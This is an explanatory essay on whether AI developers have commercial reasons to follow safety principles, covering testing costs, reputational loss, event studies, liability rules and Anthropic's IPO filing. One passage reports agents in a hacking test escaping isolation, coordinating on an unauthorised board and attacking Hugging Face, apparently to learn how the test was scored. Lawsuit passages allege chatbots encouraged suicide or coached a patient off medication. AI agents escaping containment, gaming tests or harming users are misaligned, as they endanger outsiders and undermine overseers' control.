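# Commercial incentives for AI developers to follow safety principles: bad press, liability and the pressure to be first

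## Safety principles, what they cost, and why a company might still follow them

Safety principles are rules that companies building artificial intelligence publish for their own conduct, such as which tests a model must pass before release, which safeguards it must have, and who may use it and for what. A company can write its own principles, or several companies can accept a shared set, called a code of conduct. Most of the argument about safety principles concerns frontier developers, the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier developer usually puts its main commitments into a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. For instance, the framework specifies what the company must have in place before it releases a model that could help someone build a biological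 weapon.

Governments have written some of these commitments into law, but most remain voluntary, and a company can soften a voluntary commitment once it becomes expensive. Anyone who has to rely on the principles therefore has a practical reason to care whether following them is profitable.

### What the principles require, and the cost of each

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible development as testing a system's safety and security while building it, evaluating its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that falls short. Under the paper's standard, the risks should be ones that most people would find tolerable, based on evidence that most people would accept. All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They sorted the costs of responsible development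 by type but did not quantify them.

Testing takes staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model, and losing that work probably costs a company more than the salaries and electricity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee, according to the blogger thezvi. One more engineer would bring in less than this average, but it gives a rough idea of what a company forgoes when it moves people from products to tests. Chips are scarcer still. Anthropic has warned investors that it may fall behind its competitors if it fails to divide its computing power well among its uses.

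Safeguards tend to reduce product quality. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes the cars safer but slower. Similarly, a chatbot filter that blocks dangerous biology will sometimes refuse a legitimate researcher. A company that restricts access to its product loses customers. One that refuses a line of business gives up all the revenue from it, as when a company declines to build a facial recognition system because it could harm civil liberties.

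Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed choices that cost the company money. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they include very aggressive biology filtering, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the Pentagon. The blogger accepts that the costs were substantial but suspects that other considerations forced several of these decisions. The list is therefore stronger evidence that caution is expensive than that Anthropic voluntarily accepted the expense.

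Delay is the hardest cost to estimate. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A month of extra testing would only postpone a new model's strong early sales if rivals released nothing in the meantime, but if they release on schedule, the company loses a month of those sales. It may also lose a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from entering a market before others, for example because customers find it troublesome to switch. Askell and colleagues treat this advantage as an assumption. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some markets they do better.

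### Three sources of an incentive, and why each is weaker in AI

Companies in most industries spend money on safety without being saints, and economists usually give three reasons: the market, liability and regulation.

The market rewards safety if buyers prefer safer products and can tell which ones are safe, because they will then pay less for the others or not buy them. A company that sells something dangerous also suffers a reputational loss, which is the business, staff and investment it loses because people think worse of it, apart from any fines or damages. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Regulation makes some precautions compulsory and punishes companies that skip them. It includes self-regulation, in which an industry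 writes and enforces its own rules.

Askell and colleagues argued that an AI company has the same three incentives as a carmaker or a drug company, only weaker. Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market quickly, but they do not cut safety to a minimum. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that, in older industries, the three incentives together have already made companies bear much more of the cost of a failure than AI companies do.

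They wrote that buyers cannot judge the safety of AI. A passenger cannot inspect aviation software, and a neural network is even harder to inspect, since even specialists struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor plan if an accident could be catastrophic or irreversible. I expect the argument to hold better for private users than for large firms, which can run their own tests and negotiate terms.

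Developers cannot measure safety well either. A large model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a company can sincerely believe that its system is safe when it isn't, and will then spend too little on precautions. Anthropic conceded much the same to investors seven years later, saying that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee it will spot every capability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

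An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a court buys software that predicts reoffending, for example, a biased prediction harms the accused, who had no say in the purchase. Some harms are also too diffuse to trace to one company, such as the declining trust in online sources that Askell and colleagues mention, and others could be larger than any company can pay for.

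Regulation could fill these gaps. Askell and colleagues doubted that it would do so soon, because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology and companies can move to another country. They wrote in 2019 that hardly any AI-specific regulation existed, which is now out of date. But risk is still hard to measure, and this hampers regulators as much as developers.

### The decision rule

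All this fits into one inequality. A profit-seeking company takes a precaution when

*R* + *L* + *S* > *C* + *W*

where *R* is the expected reputational loss that the precaution avoids, *L* the expected liability it avoids, *S* the profit on any extra sales it brings in, *C* its direct cost, and *W* the profit lost by waiting. Regulation has no letter of its own because most of the principles are voluntary; where a law does apply, the expected fine can go in with *L*.

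"Expected" means weighted by probability. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is *p* without the precaution and *q* with it, and an incident would cost the company *r* in lost business and *d* in damages. Then *R* = (*p* − *q*) × *r* and *L* = (*p* − *q*) × *d*. This is slightly too simple under a negligence rule, where proof of reasonable care can reduce the damages when an incident happens despite the precaution.

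In a hypothetical example, a developer considers an extra round of testing that would cost $20 million and delay a release by six weeks, losing $300 million in profit. The tests would cut the chance of an incident from 4 percent to 1 percent. An incident would cost the company $5 billion in business and $2 billion in damages, so *R* + *L* is 3 percent of $7 billion, or $210 million. Reassured customers would add another $50 million. The total benefit of $260 million is less than the $320 million cost, so the company releases without the tests.

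If the same tests took three weeks and lost the company $150 million, it would run them. If its engineers wrongly believed that the tests cut the risk by only one percentage point, it would skip even the shorter version. If the incident would do $20 billion of harm to outsiders, who could recover only $2 billion of it in court, the six-week tests would prevent an expected $600 million of harm at a cost of $320 million, but the company would still have no commercial reason to run them.

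The rule leaves out what rivals do, although *W* depends heavily on it. If every developer would prefer to be careful but fears that the others will not wait, they face a collective action problem that can lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

It also assumes that the company cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues made the same assumption, though they said plainly that they did not believe it. They reasoned that other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, nearly always favour caution, so a company that cares only about profit is a kind of worst case. They also warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

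The worst-case argument seems a little too reassuring, because people can have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that he entered the field because he thought AI would do the most to speed up the search for medical treatments. Another reason to hurry is the belief that only the leading company can make AI safe. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has complained about the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

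### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public in the United States. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that it runs to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks to the business. The prospectus is useful here because in it a frontier developer tells prospective investors how safety could make or lose them money.

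Every term of the rule appears in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, leading to incidents and "reputational harm". It also warned that an incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. This second warning matters for the size of *R* because a company's own precautions don't prevent a rival's accident. On liability, Anthropic said that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause and might not find enough insurance. On sales, it courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

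Yeni Şafak quoted Anthropic's acknowledgment that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. But skimping on safety also has direct costs. Dangerous abilities may come to light only after release, and the company might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", according to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If a precaution prevents such a recall, the savings offset some of its cost.

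The State of AI, a news site, argued that talk of catastrophe had for years been cheap advertising for Anthropic, whereas a company describes risks in a prospectus under legal liability. Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission, so omitting a risk is dangerous, while listing one has almost no downside. A risk's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that management thinks it likely. The length of the list is not much of a guide either. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

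Anthropic also had an incentive to understate risks and costs, because it was trying to sell shares. thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus is good evidence of which costs and benefits a developer recognises, but much weaker evidence of their size.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon.

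OpenAI has not gone public. It confidentially filed preliminary IPO paperwork in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he expects the company to be ready in 2027, TechCentral.ie reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's new shareholders have little voting power with which to push the company towards profit. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.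 The trust may be less of a safeguard than it looks. On thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them, and it resembles a body for good governance more than one for AI safety.

Employees have some influence because they can leave. The State of AI reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving.

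Financial pressure can influence the founders even where votes cannot. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of these costs are fixed, so a long delay would hurt its finances. But it held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, and can afford to wait longer than most companies.

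On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and would not bend to business pressure, according to a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi reads the prospectus as more guarded: Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does the same.

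## Estimating what bad press costs a developer

The term *r* in the decision rule, the business a developer would lose after a serious incident, is hard to observe. Customers who switch suppliers rarely explain why, and developers don't hear from people who decided not to apply for jobs. Economists therefore usually estimate reputational loss from share prices. This works fairly well in older industries with many comparable scandals, but much less well for AI developers.

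### How bad press becomes lost money

Bad press costs a company money only when someone acts on it. Customers can cancel, buy less, or ask for a lower price and stronger guarantees. A firm that has built its software around one developer's model can't switch quickly, so part of the loss may appear only when contracts come up for renewal.

Like customers, staff and applicants can go elsewhere. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) thought that a good reputation for safety would probably help a company attract the best talent and the most customers, but they did not measure the effect. If a developer has to pay more to fill the same posts after bad press, the extra pay is a reputational loss even if every customer stays.

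Investors matter most when a company needs to raise money. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion sells $30 billion of new shares, or about 3 percent of the company. If bad press has cut its value to $900 billion, it has to sell about 3.3 percent to raise the same amount. The existing owners lose an extra third of a percent, worth roughly $3 billion, but the company can survive that.

Officials can do the most damage because they can stop a company from operating. *R* includes the sales a company loses while it has no permit, but not any fines.

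### From a share price to a loss in dollars

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. It assumes that the share price reflects investors' forecast of all the company's future profits. If bad news makes investors expect fewer customers and higher fines, the price should fall at once, before the losses appear in the company's accounts. The fall is therefore an estimate of those later losses, and adding the two together would count the same money twice.

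Share prices move every day anyway, so the researcher has to work out what the share would have done without the news. The usual formula is

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*<sub>m</sub>)

where *R* is the share's actual return (its percentage change in price) and *R*<sub>m</sub> is the return of the whole market on the same day. The part in brackets is the predicted return. *β* is how strongly the share usually follows the market, so a share with a *β* of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent, and *α* is its average drift when the market stands still. The difference, *AR*, is the abnormal return. Multiplying it by the company's value on the day before gives the loss in dollars.

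*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends estimating *α* and *β* from about a year of daily returns, ending two days before the event so that the news can't distort the estimates. The period can be shorter; *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) gives 120 days as an example. If the news comes out gradually, the researcher adds up the abnormal returns over several days, called the event window.

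Google's launch of its chatbot Bard is the best-known AI case. In February 2023 the company published promotional material in which Bard made a factual error about a space telescope. On 8 February, as the press reported the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell about 7.7 percent. Alphabet had been worth about $1.38 trillion, so the raw loss was about $106 billion. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in language model applications, links a similar loss of $100 billion to the mistake.

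The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.1 percent that day. If we assume for simplicity that Alphabet's *β* was 1.2 and its *α* was zero, the predicted return was −1.3 percent and the abnormal return was −6.4 percent, a loss of about $88 billion.

Such a large move was probably not chance. Suppose Alphabet's abnormal return on an ordinary day is typically about 1.5 percent, or $21 billion, in either direction. Researchers usually want an effect about twice that size before they take it seriously, which here means more than $40 billion. The $5 billion of lost business in the previous section's example would be far too small to detect. Researchers detect smaller effects by averaging many events, because the random variation in an average of 100 unrelated events is only a tenth as large.

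It is much less clear that the error caused the $88 billion loss. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before, and investors were already worried about Google's search business. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes that the fall coincided with growing criticism of Alphabet's technical readiness in AI. Alphabet's shares fell again on 9 February, by more than 4 percent, so measuring over two days would make the loss considerably larger, although Bard had made no new mistake. If investors were mainly punishing Google for being behind, the episode gave developers a reason to hurry.

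An estimate that isn't adjusted for market movements can show a large loss even when the bad press had almost no effect. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a business doctoral thesis, compared Amazon's share price before and after the press reported in October 2018 that the company had scrapped a recruitment algorithm biased against women. The price fell from $93.52 to $85.97 in two days, or 8 percent, which the thesis treats as a possible effect of the news. But the S&P 500 fell more than 5 percent over the same two days, and a share with a *β* of 1.5 would have fallen about 8 percent from the market's decline alone.

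Even a well-made estimate of the fall in value combines the reputational loss, *r*, with the fines and damages that investors expect, which the decision rule counts separately as *d*. The researcher has to subtract these legal costs and treat the remainder as *r*. That remainder also includes any error in the estimate of the legal costs and the effect of any other bad news that day.

### Recalls, fraud and pollution

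In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) applied the method to drug and car recalls. Their car data included 63 recalls from 1975 to 1981. They estimated that a company's value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of a recall, and rivals' shares fell too. If this is right, a manufacturer that considers only the cost of repairs and replacements will spend far too little on avoiding recalls.

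The result for cars has not held up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) disputed it in a re-examination with the same title. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, a student thesis by Stephan, examined 201 American recalls between 1980 and 2016 and found no statistically significant effect on the manufacturers' shares, using windows of two and five days on either side of the announcement.

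The evidence on fraud is stronger. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies against which US federal authorities began enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value when the news came out. The paper attributes 24.5 percent of that loss to the correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated, and 8.8 percent to expected legal penalties. It attributes the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, defined as lower future sales and higher costs of contracts and finance.

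For a company worth $1 billion, these averages mean a loss of $380 million: $93 million for the correction, $33 million for legal penalties and $253 million for reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. It was larger at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, which are promises that business partners trust a company to keep without a written guarantee. The sample includes only companies that were caught, so a manager deciding whether to cheat would multiply these losses by the chance of getting caught.

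The results for pollution were very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fell by a statistically significant amount, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, which left little loss to attribute to reputation. According to Mirova's summary of the study, they used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured returns over two days around the first press report, although they had the fines for only 148 of the cases. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data.

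### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

One explanation is that people punish a company for harming those who do business with it. An investor who has been lied to will demand better terms next time. But a chemical company's customers get the same chemicals whether or not it poisons a river, and the people who live by the river may never have bought anything from it.

Fraud and pollution differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove much. A better test would compare both kinds of victim under the same regulators. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) did this with financial companies that British regulators had penalised. The regulators made a single public announcement in each case and included the full legal penalty, which left investors with little uncertainty. Reputational losses were nearly nine times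 the fines when the misconduct harmed customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it harmed third parties. In a 2011 version of the paper, share prices had, if anything, risen slightly after fines for harm to third parties. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU article that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

However, harming customers doesn't always damage a company's reputation. The toymaker Mattel recalled Chinese-made toys several times in 2007, amid heavy publicity, and NERA, an economics consultancy, found no effect on its share price distinguishable from zero. Together with the car recalls, this suggests that customers forgive defects more easily than deception, though none of these studies tested that directly.

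*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to American investors before and after each one. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2 percent of social harms, such as damage to public information or to democratic processes. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so the companies' lawyers apparently did not expect social harms to cost shareholders much. This evidence is indirect, because lawyers also copy standard warnings from one another.

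Concern for reputation may not be enough to prevent an AI disaster. If someone uses a chatbot to help create a dangerous virus, most of the victims will be people who aren't the developer's customers, and the chatbot will write customers' emails as well as before. Evidence from pollution and British finance suggests that the developer's reputational loss could be small compared with the harm.

But what happened to fined banks is an uncertain guide to what would happen to an AI developer after a catastrophe. Governments might shut the developer down, and its customers might be among the victims. Customers can also learn about their own risk from some accidents. A business that gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) access to its computers has good reason to care if the same developer's agents have attacked someone else.

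### What followed three AI incidents

Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, shows how quickly officials can disrupt a business. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country within days. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

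General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. The main federal penalties were trivial by comparison: $1.5 million from the road safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. The victim was an outsider, but Cruise could not operate without the trust of officials, which it lost largely because of how it reported the accident. The accident only partly explains the collapse, because Cruise had already been losing billions, and General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money the business would still need.

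Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal in January 2026, when users of Musk's social network X used it to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. Investors seem not to have minded much. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, during the scandal, and in February Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a reported value of $250 billion. Neither deal is a reliable measure of the market's opinion, because the investors in the funding round had probably agreed their terms before the scandal grew, and Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in the February deal.

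OpenAI's incident looks more serious than either of these from a safety point of view, though nobody was injured. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

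OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing. On 13 August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put its annualized revenue above $40 billion. By 29 September the figure was near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the rise is so steep for a period of under seven weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* relayed a Bloomberg report, also from 29 September, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

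These figures make it unlikely that customers or investors left in large numbers, but they don't show that the incident did OpenAI no harm. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, in early September, and nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the break-in. A reputational loss of 5 percent of its $1.4 trillion valuation would be $70 billion, enough to justify a great deal of testing, yet it wouldn't be noticeable in a valuation that rose by 64 percent. The $1.4 trillion was also only OpenAI's asking price. After the incident OpenAI paused some of its training, a cost that the sales figures don't include.

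Cruise needed a permit to sell rides, whereas xAI and OpenAI could keep selling while officials investigated. This difference probably mattered more than how bad the headlines were. It also means *r* depends on the law. If governments required a licence for frontier models, the same bad press could cost a developer far more.

### Event studies of AI incidents

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of bad press from everything else that happened to the companies, so a larger sample would help. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share values fell on average, with larger drops at small companies and in recent years. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly fits the distinction between customers and outsiders, since a wrong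 answer harms the user while an unfair decision often harms someone who never chose the product.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21 percent, but it covers only five American companies. One company with unrelated troubles could account for most of that average, so a developer should not use that figure in its calculations.

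Investors may also have expected an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk, possibly because the warning had already lowered the price. If so, the fall on the day of the incident understates the total cost, and a company that lists many risks in its filings will seem hardly hurt by scandals.

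Some researchers predict a share's movement from an index of its own industry instead of the whole market, but bad news about one company can also move its rivals' shares. If the news sends customers to competitors, the competitors' shares lift the index, and the loss looks bigger than it was. If the news frightens investors away from the whole industry, the index falls and hides part of the loss. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warned about this problem, using the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example, and noted that AI news can also move shares in apparently distant businesses such as publishing.

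The biggest gap in these studies is that they mostly cover companies that use AI rather than frontier developers. OpenAI has no public share price. Google and Meta do, but their advertising businesses can hide the effect of an AI incident. Anthropic's shares are so new that they won't have 120 days of prices until about May 2027. Many incidents are also too small to affect any share price. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund, the airline had to pay $482 plus legal costs, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?*.

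### Safety as a selling point

A good reputation can also bring in business, which the decision rule counts as *S*. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued at a WIRED event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She said that no customer asks for a less safe product, and compared a company that publishes its models' weaknesses to a carmaker that publishes its crash tests.

Some survey evidence supports her. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 technology buyers at American companies for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Their most common reason for switching models was security and safety, at 46 percent, just ahead of price at 44 percent and performance at 42 percent. However, Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the survey combined security and safety into one answer. A buyer worried about a chatbot leaking its customer list would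 have chosen that answer even if it didn't care whether the model could help a terrorist.

Developers' published research shows a similar preference for safety that customers can notice. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 percent, was about improving how models learn from human feedback, which makes chatbots less offensive and more useful. None was about the safety of many AI systems interacting, the kind of problem that appeared at Hugging Face two years later. The count leaves out unpublished work, some of which companies may have had good reasons to keep secret.

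Even when business customers want a safer model, their demand may only partly reach the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A single developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its fee with the developer, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for customers.

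An agency's cost of serving one customer, *c*, is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*h*</sup>

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* sets how expensive accidents are. The agency's own safety training is *k* and the developer's is *n*. The exponent *ρ* is less than one because the developer's general data suit the agency's task less well than the agency's own, and *h* sets how quickly training reduces accidents. If *h* is 0.5, for example, an agency that relies on its own training must do four times as much to halve the cost of accidents.

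Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits, because some of each agency's gain comes at its rivals' expense. The developer has a weaker incentive. In Tsoy's basic version, the developer bears no liability or reputational loss, so it profits from safety only by charging higher fees, and it shares that gain with the agencies. If it charges a flat subscription and both sides bargain equally well, it keeps half the gain, so it stops training once another dollar spent on safety is worth less than two dollars to its customers. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates separately, so they never make the extra payment.

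In Tsoy's model, a developer with many business customers has more reason to invest, since one round of training improves the product for all of them. It also invests more under subscriptions than when it charges by the amount of text processed. Making the developer liable for accidents has similar effects. The conclusions could change if several developers competed for the agencies, which the main analysis does not cover. Tsoy also did not test the model against data from real companies.

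Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. A travel agency will pay to avoid those errors because it bears their cost, but it has almost no commercial reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen.

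## Estimating what a developer pays when its product does harm

Customers and investors may not care much about harm to outsiders, but a court can make a company pay for it. These payments are the damages, *d*, in the decision rule. They are usually much smaller than the harm, because a victim has to prove several things to be paid anything.

### From an injury to a payment

The claimant first has to show that the company owed her a duty of care. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge reasoned that, if Garcia's allegations were true, the company owed a duty because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

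A duty is harder to establish when a user attacks someone else. OpenAI faces several suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Next, the claimant has to show either that the company took less than reasonable care (a breach) or that its product was defective. Then she has to prove causation, which is especially difficult after a suicide because the jury has to decide what the person would have done without the chatbot. Other deaths leave clearer evidence of causation. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule that reduced her medication to nothing over about 25 days. A medical examiner attributed her death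 to epilepsy, and the parents say in their complaint that the level of the drug in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI had not yet answered in court.

The harm must also be a kind that the law compensates. Death, injury and medical bills qualify, but nobody can sue over a general decline in trust. A jury can add punitive damages for reckless conduct.

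Even then, the company has defences. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who they say ChatGPT encouraged to kill himself. OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In many American states, a jury that accepts such an argument reduces the award by the victim's share of the blame. Developers can also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, or argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. The judge in Garcia's case said she was not prepared to treat the answers as speech at that stage.

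Most claims that survive these objections end in a settlement. *Product Liability and Safety*, by the BakerHostetler lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), points out that a defendant can face heavy costs long before trial, when it has to hand over documents about its design decisions and internal tests. Even a defendant that would probably win may settle because juries are unpredictable.

In a hypothetical example, an incident injures 200 people and does $5 million of harm to each, or $1 billion in total. If a quarter of them sue and 60 percent of those recover the full amount, the company pays $150 million. Legal fees of $1 million per claimant add $50 million, bringing the company's cost to $200 million, a fifth of the harm. Punitive damages would raise that cost to the full $1 billion only if the average total award were more than six times the claimant's loss.

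### How the liability rule changes the incentive

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that had broken loose and sunk should have kept someone on board. He proposed a test for negligence. A precaution is due when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. Since few precautions remove a risk completely, economists read *P* as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

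Suppose a chatbot company could add a safeguard that recognises signs of suicidal thinking, ends the conversation and offers a crisis line. It would cost $3 million a year, including lost business, and would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. Reasonable care requires the safeguard at that cost, but would not at $4.5 million, because it reduces the expected harm by $4 million a year.

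If every victim sues and recovers in full, the company's expected yearly cost depends on the rule as follows:

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $3 million |
| Negligence | $5 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million |

Negligence and strict liability both make the safeguard worth buying. Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm because the company was careful. Strict liability makes the company pay for that harm, which also gives it a reason to consider whether to offer the product so widely. If teenagers account for most of the remaining harm and bring in little revenue, the company will stop serving them.

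Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would find hard to assess. A jury can see that an app has no age check, but it can hardly judge whether the engineers should have trained the model differently. But a company that pays for every accident may withdraw a product that does more good than harm, because it can't charge users for all of the good. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongs outside a contract, could halt the growth of American software.

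Product liability in the United States often falls short of strict liability. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a faulty item, such as a cracked bottle. But most complaints about chatbots concern the design, which is the same for every user. Hyperdimensional notes that influential guidance for judges, published in 1998, moved design cases to a test that resembles negligence, in which a product's risks are weighed against its utility. Under that guidance, the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

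California law is more favorable to claimants. Once they prove that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would be difficult for a developer that has never measured the risks.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

If a chatbot is a service, none of these product rules applies and the victim would have to prove negligence. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California litigation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

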